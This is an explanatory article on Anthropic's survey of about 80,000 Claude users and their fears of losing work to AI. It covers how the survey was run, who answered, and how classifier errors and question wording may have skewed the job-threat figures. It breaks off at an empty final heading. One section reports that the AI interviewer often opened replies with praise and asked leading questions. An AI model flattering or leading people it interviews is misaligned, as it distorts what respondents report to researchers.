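# Anthropic's 2026 survey of 81,000 Claude users on fears of losing work to AI

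## What the survey was and what it reported

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, invited users of its chat site to be interviewed about AI by a version of Claude. Within a week 80,508 people had done so. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, which Anthropic published on 22 April 2026, analyzes what those people said about work and income. About a fifth of them voiced concern about economic displacement, meaning the loss of work or earnings to AI. People in occupations where Claude was already doing more of the work feared for their own jobs more often.

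Anthropic's survey consisted of interviews with open questions about what people hoped AI would do for them and what they feared from it. The figures on jobs are based on whatever respondents happened to mention.

### From the interviews to the reports

Before the survey, Anthropic (2025) introduced its interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 4 December 2025. The tool is a version of Claude that works from a set list of questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers. The company had already tried it on 1,250 professionals from crowdworking platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative trades. That trial dealt directly with work, and 55% of the general workforce group expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future, while 41% felt secure and thought human skills irreplaceable.

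Those 1,250 people are separate from the 80,508. On the day it published the trial, Anthropic opened a new 10-to-15-minute interview to holders of personal Claude accounts and kept it open for a week. This interview covered a broader subject, people's vision of AI's place in their lives.

Anthropic published the first analysis of the new interviews, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, on 18 March 2026 (the "March report" from here on). Saffron Huang led the project, ran the analysis and wrote the text. The respondents came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages, and Anthropic believes the survey is the largest qualitative study ever done. The largest earlier ones it could find, a video archive of Holocaust testimony and a World Bank project on poverty, had about 60,000 participants each.

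The March report covered hopes and fears in general. The interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, and the largest group, 19%, wanted it to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work. Smaller groups wanted personal growth, help with running their lives, or free time. About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common fear was unreliability, at 27%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22%, with the loss of human autonomy just behind. Respondents could raise several worries and raised 2.3 on average. Concern about jobs and the economy predicted a person's overall attitude to AI more strongly than any other concern, which gave Anthropic some reason to look at the economic answers separately.

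It did so in the study of 22 April, the "April report". Its named authors are Maxim Massenkoff, who led the analysis and wrote the report, and Huang, who had led the interviews. They used the December transcripts, with no new interviews, to answer economic questions about what each person does for a living, how far along they are in their career, whether they fear for their job and whether AI has made them more productive. They then compared the answers with the company's records of how people use Claude.

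On the same day Anthropic (2026) launched the Economic Index Survey, which goes to a small random sample of Claude users each month and asks them directly which work tasks they hand over, whether hiring and roles are changing around them, and what they expect over the next year. Massenkoff and Huang had written in the April report that their findings should be confirmed by surveys with direct questions. In June Anthropic (2026) published the first results, from about 9,700 people whose answers it could link to their own use of Claude. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, the company's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

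### The headline results

One fifth of the respondents voiced concern about economic displacement. Fear for one's own job was more common in occupations with high "observed exposure", Anthropic's measure of how much of an occupation's work Claude does. Early-career respondents expressed that fear much more often than senior ones. It was also more common among people who reported that Claude had sped up their existing tasks the most. Productivity gains were largest in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations.

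These results use two measures, one broader than the other. The figure of one fifth covers any worry about displacement, including worry on behalf of other people. One software developer, for instance, was thinking of junior positions. The figure is approximate, and the March report gives 22% for concern about jobs and the economy, which includes wages and inequality, and 18% for displacement alone. The comparisons between occupations, career stages and speedups use a stricter measure, perceived job threat, which counts only respondents who said that AI is already replacing or substantially reducing their own role, or is likely to do so soon.

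In March Anthropic reported that worry about displacement was spread fairly evenly across job categories. A month later it reported that worry rose with exposure. Both can be true, since a teacher may fear for the labour market as much as a programmer does and still feel that their own job is safe. In the April report, elementary school teachers were less worried about their own displacement than software engineers were.

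### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Comparing how much of the work Claude does in different occupations requires dividing that work into countable pieces, which economists do by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A new technology usually takes over some of a job's tasks rather than the whole job at once. Massenkoff and his colleague Peter McCrory give the example of teaching in the labour-market study that Anthropic published earlier in 2026. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers count as less exposed than people whose entire job can be done remotely. Tasks also recur across occupations. Designers, photographers, security screeners and radiologists all have to recognise visual patterns, so a tool that does this well would affect all four occupations without necessarily eliminating any of them.

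The list of tasks comes from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a public catalogue of American occupations. The U.S. Department of Labor sponsors it and keeps it current through continuing surveys of workers. It covers more than 900 occupations and describes the knowledge and skills each requires and the work it involves. According to O\*NET, the catalogue contains more than 19,000 task statements. These describe American jobs, but the December respondents lived all over the world. An accountant in Seoul, for example, may do a somewhat different mix of tasks from the mix O\*NET lists for accountants.

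Anthropic had been matching Claude's conversations to this catalogue for more than a year before the April report. In February 2025 Anthropic (2025) launched the Economic Index, a series of publications on the work tasks people give Claude. For the first edition, an automated tool matched each of about a million conversations to the closest O\*NET task, without showing the conversations to the researchers. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37% of the conversations, though those occupations employ only 3.4% of American workers. In roughly 36% of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks, and in only about 4% did they use it for three quarters or more.

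Observed exposure, a measure developed from such data, is the share of an occupation's work that Claude is seen doing. It gives more weight to tasks that take up more of the working day and to tasks that people hand over whole rather than work through with Claude. Anthropic has acknowledged from the start that the underlying records may not show whether a request is part of someone's job. A request for help with a chapter, for example, may come from a professional editor or from somebody writing a novel at the weekend.

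### Worries, forecasts and lost jobs

Anthropic used classifiers to sort the 80,508 free-form interviews, which were too many to sort by hand. Each classifier was Claude with a written instruction to read an interview and categorize it, for example by inferring the speaker's occupation or rating their gain in productivity on a scale from 1 to 7. The right category is not always obvious. One software engineer in the April report was concerned "pretty much 24/7" about losing the job "eventually" to AI, and a person or model sorting that answer has to decide whether "eventually" is soon enough to count as a perceived job threat.

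Anthropic reports the results as percentages of respondents, and differences between groups in percentage points. If 10% of one group and 15% of another fear for their jobs, the gap is five percentage points, even though the second figure is 50% higher than the first. As its central finding, Anthropic reports that perceived job threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every ten points of exposure. If 10% of people in one occupation felt threatened, one would expect about 11.3% to feel threatened in an occupation ten points more exposed.

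Being afraid of losing a job to AI is also different from predicting it. The worries recorded in the December interviews did not have to come with a date or a probability, so someone could worry about losing their job to AI while thinking it rather unlikely, or expecting it only in the distant future. For the June results, Anthropic asked people how likely they were to lose their job within the next twelve months, and 10% chose "likely" or "very likely". Fewer than half of those people named AI as the cause when the survey asked what lay behind their answer, so the 10% figure is not purely a forecast about AI.

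A few of the interviews describe job losses. A technical support specialist in the United States described a layoff in May at a company that wanted an AI system to do the job. Such accounts were much less common than fears. In the March report, 18% of respondents raised economic displacement, with 14% expecting it and 4% having experienced it or seen it first-hand. The 4% is not a rate of job loss, because it includes people who saw displacement happen to someone else and because Claude's users are not a representative sample of workers. People also have harms other than layoffs in mind, such as graduates failing to get jobs because companies have stopped hiring junior staff.

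### What people say and what the AI does

The study drew interest mainly because it combined what people say about their jobs with records of what the AI does in those jobs, which researchers usually have to study separately. Earlier editions of the Economic Index could show that Claude handled many programming tasks, but not how programmers felt about it. Pollsters know what people fear, but they have at best those people's own accounts of how much AI does in their line of work.

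Massenkoff and Huang matched respondents to exposure scores by occupation. If a classifier inferred that a respondent was an accountant, for example, the analysis used the score for accountants in general. The scores therefore cannot show whether the accountants who use Claude most heavily are also the ones who worry most. The follow-up survey was the first to link people's answers about work to their own Claude sessions.

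Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the link between survey answers and usage data than it supports. Rocking Robots, a trade site, concluded that workers "already know what the data shows" and that policymakers and employers should take note. Respondents seem to know roughly which kinds of work people use Claude for, but a correlation between use and fear does not show whether heavy use leads to lost jobs.

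Four kinds of evidence bear on that question. One is the open interviews, which give people's reasons in their own words. A worry that somebody raises unprompted probably matters to them, but a respondent who never mentioned jobs may have been untroubled or may have been talking about something else. Usage records avoid this ambiguity because they capture behaviour directly, but they cover only one company's products and don't show what people feel or what happens to them afterwards.

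In structured surveys and polls, everyone answers the same question, which makes the percentages easier to compare, and those percentages tend to be much higher. In a poll of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses from AI. About 25% of the North Americans who took the December interview raised jobs or the economy. Part of that gap must reflect who answered, since the poll covered the public and the interviews covered people who had chosen to use Claude. People also tend to report more fears when a pollster suggests them than when they have to come up with them on their own, so neither figure is simply the true level of worry.

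Employment data record who has work, is looking for it or has just been hired. They come closest to measuring the outcome people fear, but they arrive late and do not identify the cause. Massenkoff and McCrory used a large official US household survey to compare workers in highly exposed occupations with workers in occupations where they saw almost no use of Claude. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the exposed group since late 2022, and only tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people. By their own rough estimate, the method would detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point, so it could miss a smaller effect.

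## How an AI interviewed 80,508 people

Anthropic invited users to the survey inside Claude. On 9 December 2025, a developer at a start-up received a pop-up invitation in the Claude desktop app to take part in research about "Your vision for the future of AI". The developer agreed and later published the whole conversation under the title *anthropic research subject #80,508*.

Anthropic offered the interview to everyone on its personal plans (Free, Pro and Max), but not to users of Claude for Work, which it sells to organisations, or of its programming interface. Before people agreed to take part, Anthropic told them that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. Its terms for the December sessions also let it use the answers to improve its models and keep them for up to five years. If a user had switched on Memory, a setting that lets Claude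 draw on earlier chats, Claude could also do so during the interview, so it may have had information about some people's jobs before they mentioned them.

### The four main questions

The interviewer first asked, "What's the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?" It then asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. Finally, it asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", and Anthropic used the answers to rank people's worries.

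None of these questions is about the respondent's own job. People could bring it up at any point, and many did, since they use Claude for work. But someone could finish the interview without mentioning a job if, for example, they had last used a chatbot to plan a holiday, wished for more time with their children and feared that AI would spread false news.

Follow-up questions sometimes led people away from the subject of work. Anthropic found that many respondents began by talking about productivity but moved on to other things when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would bring them. A wish to automate e-mail, for example, became a wish to spend more time with family. The interviewer asked about concerns later and referred back to the vision the person had described. Someone who had just talked about family may have been less likely to think of losing work to AI than if the question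 had come earlier.

### A trial that did ask about work

The same tool followed a different plan in the earlier trial on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's researchers gave the model their goals, hypotheses and advice on good interviewing. The model drafted an ordered list of questions, the researchers edited it, and the model then held interviews of 10 to 15 minutes. The goal for the general workforce group was to understand how people fitted AI into their work. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their occupation, so Anthropic did not have to guess it from the conversation.

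In that group, 55% were anxious about their future, while about a fifth of the December respondents raised economic displacement. The difference in questions cannot explain the whole gap, because the trial drew on a different pool of people and anxiety about one's future with AI is broader than fear of losing work. But the trial's interviews focused on AI at work, which very likely contributed to the gap.

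Worry also varied by field. Economic anxiety was common in interviews with creative workers. A voice actor said that industrial voice work had more or less died out. Scientists generally did not fear losing their work to AI. A microbiologist said that some steps in growing a bacterial strain depended on recognising exact colours, which people seldom write down.

The trial also gives a reason for caution about self-reports. In the general workforce group, 65% said AI's main role in their work was augmentation (working through tasks with it) and 35% said it was automation (handing tasks over to it). Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed 47% augmentation and 49% automation. The gap may be partly because the two samples differed, or because people rework Claude's output after a chat ends, which the records would miss. But Anthropic also acknowledges that people may see their use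 of AI as more collaborative than it is.

### One interview in full

The developer's transcript contains the four main questions, a closing invitation to add anything else, and seven follow-ups. The developer had last used a chatbot to write code for work and to rewrite a social media post. They wished for an AI that would take over research and planning, leaving them free to be "the conductor of the symphony". The interviewer kept returning to this image for the rest of the conversation.

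When the interviewer asked what developments would go against this vision, the developer named tools that produce impressive results from almost no input. If they work that well, the developer said, "maybe I'm not providing value by being specific". The interviewer later asked what this would mean for the developer's "work or identity", and the developer talked about whether careful thinking would still be worth the time. The developer also objected to people who want autonomous systems to replace much of the economy, and thought such systems were a long way off.

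Readers might disagree about whether the remark about the economy shows that the developer worries about losing work to AI. The developer never discussed how secure the start-up job was, and the interviewer never asked.

Many of the interviewer's replies began with praise, such as "That's a powerful image" or "That's beautifully articulated". Human interviewers usually try to avoid this. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on another AI interviewing system, counts a question as leading if it adds new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the previous answer. Such praise probably encourages people to say more about what they have already raised, and so makes them less likely to raise anything new.

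In the March report, the question about progress is whether AI had ever taken a step towards the person's vision. In the transcript, the interviewer instead asked the developer to describe a time when working with AI had felt like such a step, which assumes there had been one. Anyone with no such experience would have had to correct the interviewer. If it often asked the question this way, the reported share who said AI had taken a step towards their vision, 81%, is probably somewhat too high.

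### Where the respondents lived

The respondents were far from evenly spread over their 159 countries. Anthropic gives these approximate numbers by region:

| Region | Respondents |
|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 |
| Western Europe | 15,000 |
| East Asia | 10,000 |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 |
| South Asia | 5,000 |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 |
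| Oceania | 2,000 |
| Middle East | 2,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 |
| North Africa | 1,000 |
| Central Asia | under 1,000 |

Almost half of the sample came from North America and Western Europe, and about 6% came from South Asia, where about a quarter of humanity lives. The journalist Rachel Sim put the number of respondents in the United Kingdom at 3,219, more than in all of sub-Saharan Africa. People in richer regions raised jobs and the economy somewhat more often, so the uneven spread pushes the worldwide figure up a little.

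### Which way the biases run

Everyone in the sample already used Claude and, as Anthropic points out, had found enough value in AI to keep using it. The survey therefore missed people who avoid AI, including those who avoid it because it threatens their trade, which should lower the share who worry. On the other hand, people use Claude heavily for programming, and a sample with many programmers will have a larger share of people with reason to fear for their jobs than the workforce at large. It is unclear which effect is larger.

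The respondents also chose to take part, and people who accept an invitation to discuss the future of AI probably have stronger views on it, positive or negative, than people who close the pop-up. Anthropic expects such volunteers to report more productivity benefits than the average user. The main text of the March report gives no response rate, so the 80,508 could be a large or a tiny share of those who saw the invitation.

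Anthropic also left out people who started the interview but did not answer the question about concerns. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity*, a second-hand summary by a news aggregator, Anthropic filtered 112,846 responses down to 80,508. If that is right, it dropped 29% of them. Some of those people may have stopped because they had no worries to report, in which case leaving them out raises the percentages. In the extreme case, where none of the excluded people worried about displacement, the 18% in the March report would fall to about 13%.

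The restriction to personal accounts probably works the other way, and the survey may well understate workers' fear that their employers will replace them. Anthropic warns that people with personal accounts may be more likely to see the gains from AI as their own, while business users may more often say that the gains go to their employers. Employees whose companies have adopted Claude and are tracking the savings could still have answered from a personal account, but the survey did not reach them at work.

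The order of the questions may also have reduced the number of worries people mentioned. Anthropic concedes that asking about hopes first may have kept people's minds on the positive, and that some may have put in less effort by the time they reached the question about concerns. The effect cannot have been overwhelming, since only about 11% of respondents expressed no concern at all.

The wording of the question about concerns probably matters more for the figures on jobs, and on balance lowered the share of people who mentioned them. The question asked how AI could *develop* in an unwelcome way, which invited complaints about the technology, such as unreliable answers or excessive restrictions, more than thoughts about the labour market. It also tied people's concerns to what they had wished for from AI. An entrepreneur in Honduras dreamed of relaxing while AI did the work, and someone with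 that dream wants work to be automated. The phrase "or what you value" left room for other worries, but people had to think of them unaided.

It may not lower that share equally for everyone, however. A programmer who has spent most of the interview talking about code may be more likely to bring up job loss than a nurse who has spent it talking about how to sleep better. Part of any difference in worry between occupations could therefore come from what people happened to discuss in their interviews.

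### Anthropic's reply on interview structure

Anthropic argues that the structure of the interview cannot fully explain why people who raised a benefit of AI were more likely than others to raise the matching harm. It examined five such pairs, including emotional support and emotional dependence, and economic empowerment and economic displacement. If the interview structure had created these links, Anthropic reasons, they would be about equally strong in all five pairs and in all groups of people. Instead, people raised both sides between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as the baseline rate, depending on the pair, and some pairs differed a good deal between groups.

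The same question structure can produce a strong link in one pair and a weak one in another. Many people who are asked what would run against a wish for emotional support will readily think of dependence, but mass unemployment is a less obvious opposite to the wish to start a business.

The ratios would also differ because of arithmetic. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, so even if everyone who complained that AI's time savings were illusory had also mentioned saving time, their rate would be only twice the general rate. Only 16% mentioned emotional support, so the ratio for that pair could in principle exceed six.

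The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share *p* of respondents mention the benefit and a share *q* the harm, and that the correlation between the two is *r*. People then mention both more often than chance would predict by a factor of

1 + *r* × √[(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*pq*)].

Anthropic reports an average correlation of 0.25 across the five pairs. If every pair had that correlation, the factor would be about 1.5 for time-saving and 2.6 for emotional support. A link of equal strength in every pair would therefore produce much of the variation that Anthropic cites as evidence that the strength differs. The strength does vary somewhat, since the correlation for the economic pair was only 0.16.

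Anthropic's better argument is that people who wanted emotional support from AI were more concerned about coming to depend on it than about being denied it. The wording of the question does not easily explain this, because people who had simply reversed their wishes should have feared being denied support.

Both arguments concern which hopes and fears go together, so neither helps much with the figures on jobs. An interview can lower the number of people who mention jobs without changing those links. Asking a random half of the respondents about their concerns first would test this directly.

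### Whether people answer an AI as they would a person

The respondents were also talking to an AI, and they might have answered a human interviewer differently. Direct comparisons are recent and small. In October 2026, *Can AI interview?* still described the lack of a systematic comparison of data quality as a gap in the research, and its own experiment had 41 participants.

In a pilot study for *AInterviewer* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with a trained human interviewer or an AI. The AI-led interviews produced more text in total because the AI wrote its questions much faster. Answers to the AI and to humans scored the same for relevance. Answers to humans scored slightly higher for specificity, 3.8 against 3.5. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pilot was too small to rule out a real one.

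*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with no human interviewers, in which chatbots within a web survey asked 1,800 participants to elaborate on their answers and sorted those answers into categories on the spot. Participants gave more detailed and informative answers but found the experience slightly worse. They also tended to agree with the chatbot, which led it to assign some categories wrongly. Anthropic's interviewer did not ask the developer to confirm any categories, but it restated the developer's answers before most of its questions, and some respondents will have left an inexact summary uncorrected.

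People may speak more openly to an AI than to a human about a sensitive subject such as losing a job. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for topics such as money, where people may adjust their answers to look good to a human. In the surveys reported in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), which covered personal finances and crime, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI as with a person. Of the 66 people who gave their views in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% said they felt less pressure with the AI than with a human researcher.

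People generally seem to like these interviewers. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew that they were talking to an AI and rated it polite, clear and impartial. The survey company Guided Surveys quotes similar feedback on Anthropic Interviewer, with 97.6% of participants rating their satisfaction at five or more out of seven. These ratings don't show whether people give an AI the same answers they would give a human, and the software engineering study did not compare its answers with any from human-led interviews. The ratings also don't show how people talk about AI when the interviewer is an AI. Claude users who tell Claude that they fear being replaced are talking to the product they are worried about and, indirectly, to the company that sells it. Some will soften their criticism, while others will welcome the chance to complain to the company.

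## How a model turned the answers into numbers

The interview had no fields for occupation, career stage or job security, so Anthropic's classifiers inferred all three from what people said. The April report describes the main rules, which left much to the model's judgement, and gives example prompts in an appendix.

### Occupation and career stage

Claude inferred people's occupations from their answers to the opening question, about the last thing they had used a chatbot for, or from hints elsewhere in the interview. A single task can be a poor guide to someone's job. In *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*, a transcript that another participant posted online, the person had last used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find out why some privacy software had broken the wifi on a desktop computer. That person could be a network engineer, or could have an unrelated job and like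 tinkering with computers.

A summary of Anthropic's report, published on Fabio Giglietto's website, says that about 11% of respondents, or roughly 8,900 people, stated their occupation outright. Anthropic reran the analysis on this group to check that the results did not depend on guesses about occupation. The summary gives no figures from the check.

Claude looked for similar hints about career stage and found enough in about half of the interviews. It put several users in the early-career group because they mentioned homework, and many others in the senior group because they talked about running a business or hiring people. Some of these guesses will be wrong, since a 45-year-old nurse may have homework from an evening course and a founder may be 22.

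The early-career and senior groups are hard to compare even when the model classifies people correctly. Some of the early-career group are students, who may not yet have a job to lose, and some of the senior group own the business they work in, so no employer can lay them off. Any difference in worry between the groups therefore partly reflects the difference between students and business owners, as well as between junior and senior employees.

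### Productivity and speed

Claude rated the change in each person's productivity from 1 to 7. Anthropic first tried an ordinary scale, but nearly everyone who got a rating scored 6 or 7, so it gave more of the points to degrees of improvement. On the final scale, 1 means less productive and 2 means no change, which most seven-point scales put at 4. Points 3 to 7 range from "slightly more productive" to "transformatively more productive". The average rating was 5.1, which corresponds to "substantially more productive".

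The examples show how much interpretation the ratings involved. Claude gave a 5 to someone who had done four hours' work in half the time, which is a fairly easy answer to rate. It gave a 2 to someone who had used AI to fix code on a website and needed several passes. That person never said AI had made no difference, and another reader might have chosen 3 or given no rating.

Claude rated speedup on a separate scale from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), with 4 meaning no change. It also sorted gains by type, so an accountant who had cut a two-hour task to 15 minutes counted under speed, and a newcomer who could now build software counted under scope.

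Many people said too little for Claude to rate. The percentages in the April report therefore have different denominators:

| What Claude inferred | Respondents covered |
|---|---|
| Occupation | about 11% stated it outright; the main text gives no total for stated and inferred together |
| Career stage | about half |
| Productivity gain | 58%; the other 42% gave no clear indication |
| Speedup | no figure in the main text |
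| Who benefits from the gain | about a quarter |
| Perceived job threat | everyone in the group, with silence counted as no threat |

Some results depend heavily on the denominator. Anthropic reports that 10% of those who named a beneficiary said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. Only a quarter of respondents named a beneficiary, so that is about 2.5% of the sample, or about 2,000 people.

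### Four measures of worry

Anthropic published four different measures of worry about work, and three of them are close enough in size to be easily confused.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Jobs and economy" (March) | Concern about job loss, unemployment, wages, inequality or other harm to workers and the economy | 22.3% of respondents |
| Economic displacement as a harm (March) | Substantial discussion of displacement anywhere in the interview | 18%: 4% had seen it, 14% expected it |
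| Concern about displacement (April) | Any voiced worry about displacement, for oneself or others | "one fifth" of respondents |
| Perceived job threat (April) | A statement that AI is already replacing or substantially reducing the speaker's own role, or is likely to soon | Reported by occupation, career stage and speedup |

To get the 22.3% figure, Anthropic had Claude sort the answers to one question, about unwelcome ways AI could develop, into 13 main concerns.

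For the 18%, Claude searched the whole interview. This measure covers a narrower subject, because a person worried only about inequality would not count, but it draws on more text, which can make a large difference. When Claude classified answers to the question about concerns, 27% of people were concerned about unreliability, but 37% complained somewhere in the interview that unreliable answers got in the way of good decisions. The 18% need not be a subset of the 22.3%, because someone could have described a layoff early in the conversation and then named surveillance as their concern. The 4% who had seen displacement first-hand excludes people who had only read about it in the news.

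The April report's "one fifth" could be either March figure rounded, or the result of a new classification. Anthropic does not define it more exactly in the main text. The report's examples include a market researcher who thought AI might replace their work in the future, and a developer whose project managers had started assigning harder tickets once AI arrived. The developer's complaint is more about workload than displacement.

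To detect perceived job threat, Claude had to find and interpret direct quotes in which people indicated that their own role was at risk. Requiring a quote is sensible because anyone with the transcript can check that the person said it, but they may still disagree about what the person meant. The market researcher was talking about their own work, but "in the future" and "may" leave it unclear whether the change is likely or near.

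Some accounts of the study already omit these distinctions. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), a paper on AI tools for programmers, gives the result as roughly one fifth "of workers in AI-exposed jobs". That figure is the share of all respondents, including students and people out of work. The share of people in highly exposed jobs who feared for their own role is a different number.

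### Worries that people did not mention

Anthropic put people who gave no clear indication of their productivity, 42% of the sample, in a separate category rather than assuming that AI had done nothing for them. But it counted people who never discussed their job security as reporting no threat.

If Anthropic had treated productivity in the same way, it would have reported that 55% of people gained from AI and 45% did not, which would clearly have been misleading. If it had instead treated job threat the way it treated productivity, it would have calculated the percentage only among people who mentioned their own prospects. That percentage would be higher, and probably much too high, because people who feel secure have less reason to mention them.

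In the March figures, 11% of respondents expressed no concern about AI and 22% raised jobs or the economy. The other two thirds had worries about AI but did not mention jobs or the economy. Some of them may also have feared for their jobs but not thought of it when they answered.

The percentage of people who mention a worry is the percentage who have it multiplied by the chance that a worried person mentions it. In a made-up example, 30% of people in each of two occupations fear for their jobs, but half of the worried people mention it in one occupation and a third in the other. The survey would record 15% and 10%. Even a perfect classifier would report this five-point gap, because it classifies only what people said.

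### What random errors do to the results

Sensitivity and specificity measure a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a worry whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of people without that worry whom it does not flag. The figures below are invented because Anthropic has given neither number for job threat in the main text of its reports.

Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 people said their job is under threat, a true rate of 5%, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It correctly flags 400 of the 500, but it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,500, which is 285 people. In total it flags 685, so the recorded rate is 6.85%. Because the worry is rare, a 3% error rate among everyone else is enough to make more than 40% of the flags wrong.

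The general formula, for a true rate *p*, is

recorded rate = 0.03 + 0.77 × *p*.

The 0.77 is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so any difference between two groups shrinks to 77% of its true size. If 5% of one occupation and 15% of another feel threatened, the recorded rates are 6.85% and 14.55%, a gap of 7.7 points instead of ten. The slope of worry against exposure shrinks by the same proportion.

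Mistakes about occupation flatten the slope further. Suppose Claude assigns a fifth of people an occupation at random from the same overall mix of jobs. Their exposure scores would then be unrelated to their worries, and the slope would lose another fifth, leaving 0.77 × 0.8, or about 62% of its true size. If all of these invented error rates were correct, the reported slope of 1.3 percentage points for every ten points of exposure would imply a true slope of about 2.1. Confusing similar occupations flattens the slope less than random mistakes do. Mistaking a web developer for a software engineer hardly matters, because Claude does a lot of the work in both occupations.

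With 80,508 interviews, random sampling noise is small in the overall percentages. A larger sample would not remove the classification errors, because the same classifier would make the same kinds of mistake in the additional interviews.

### How errors can create a pattern

The arithmetic above assumes that Claude misclassifies worry at the same rate in every occupation, and that its mistakes about occupation are unrelated to worry. If so, errors can only weaken a real relationship, and Anthropic's slope would, if anything, understate it. But Claude inferred both job and worry from the same interviews, sometimes perhaps from the same sentence, so the two kinds of mistake may well be connected.

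Mistakes in classifying people's jobs can create a link between exposure and worry where none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 programmers and 1,000 people in jobs where Claude does little, and exactly 10% of each group feel threatened. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 worried people in the less exposed group express their fear by talking about code. An events organiser, for example, might say that AI now writes the booking scripts that used to make them indispensable. If Claude mistakes these 20 people for programmers, the programming group has 120 worried people out of 1,020, or 11.8%, and the other group has 80 out of 980, or 8.2%. If the two groups' exposure differed by 50 points, this 3.6-point gap would mean that worry rose by 0.7 points for every ten points of exposure, more than half the increase Anthropic reported.

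Associations Claude learned in training could have a similar effect. A model trained on years of articles about AI replacing programmers might classify "I'll lose this job eventually" as an imminent threat when a programmer says it, and as a vague remark when a teacher does. Suppose 5% of people in each occupation are worried and the classifier correctly flags 80% of them, but it also wrongly flags 6% of unworried programmers and only 3% of unworried teachers. It would record 9.7% of programmers and 6.85% of teachers as threatened.

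Neither of these errors would be enough by itself to produce the threefold difference that Anthropic found between the most and least exposed quarters of its respondents, but they could account for part of it. Without a hand-labelled sample, it is hard to know whether the true relationship is stronger or weaker than the reported one.

Anthropic reportedly limited the analysis to people who stated their occupation, which is a good way to avoid the error with the events organiser. This does little to stop a model from interpreting the same words differently for programmers and teachers, because the model still has information about the person's job. Anthropic could remove every reference to the job from the quotes before asking Claude to rate them.

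The comparison between speedup and job threat is more vulnerable to bias than the one with exposure, because the speedup and job threat ratings both come from the interview. A person who talks dramatically, saying that AI now does everything in seconds and will soon do everyone's job, may get a high rating on both because of how they speak. Exposure scores come from a separate source, the records of what people use Claude for.

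### What Anthropic has checked

In the main text of the April report, Anthropic acknowledges that its inferences about occupation, career stage and other variables could be wrong. Neither that text nor the main text of the March report gives a rate of agreement between Claude and human readers. Anthropic staff reviewed the quotes selected for publication in March to find details that might identify someone, not to check whether Claude had understood the speaker.

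For a 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic published how often the model's labels matched those of human raters on 100 conversations. The labels matched 94% of the time on whether a conversation was about creating content, 90% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 84% on the type of emotional conversation. Anthropic also tested its sentiment classifier on film reviews, and the classifier correctly told positive from negative 92% of the time.

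Anthropic had earlier used artificial data with known answers to test a tool that groups Claude conversations by topic. *Clio*, its paper on the tool, reports that the tool reconstructed the true distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. The overall distribution is easier to get right than each conversation, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. That accuracy would be enough for a figure such as "one fifth of respondents", but comparing occupations depends on matching the right worry to the right person.

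These results make it plausible that Claude reads interviews competently, and the newer models are presumably better at it, but they don't measure the error rate for job threat. High agreement can also be misleading when a category is rare. If 5% of people feel threatened, a classifier that never flags anybody will agree with a human reader 95% of the time. The invented classifier with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity would score only slightly better, at about 96%. Anthropic would need to publish sensitivity and specificity separately for a measure like this one, preferably with separate figures for more and less exposed occupations.

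### Whether outsiders can repeat the coding

Outside researchers cannot currently repeat the analysis from the original interviews, because the terms for the December sessions limit access to Anthropic personnel with a need to know. The March report links to a public wall of quotes, but these are excerpts chosen for publication, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026), Cotter, De and Kumar, who study digital technology at Penn State, point out that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts or hypotheses behind the interviewer's follow-up questions. They argue that readers trust research less when they cannot see how the researchers' assumptions affected it. The same concern applies to the instructions for sorting the answers.

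Anthropic was more open with its earlier trial, releasing all the interview data from those 1,250 professionals with their consent. Anyone can run a classifier on the data and compare its labels with their own reading. This would show how well a model recognises worry about work in similar interviews, although the trial's questions were different.

That openness put participants' privacy at risk. In January 2026, *Re-identification of Participants in the Anthropic Interviewer Dataset* (2026) showed that an AI agent with web search could identify some of the participants with a few ordinary prompts. The paper describes the method only in general terms, to avoid helping others do it. The December respondents talked about illness, grief and war as well as work, so Anthropic has a good reason not to publish their 80,508 transcripts, which could do considerable harm.

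Anthropic could let outsiders check the results without publishing the interviews in full. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, it says it may share responses with selected outside researchers or journalists, depending on the choices people make during the session. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a separate pilot in which outsiders studied Claude usage data but saw only aggregated results, not the conversations. The company found the process slow and demanding. If it offered the December interviews on those terms, researchers could try a stricter definition of job threat and see whether the slope changed. They still could not check whether Claude had labelled any particular person correctly, because they could not read what that person said.

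### Research on models as coders

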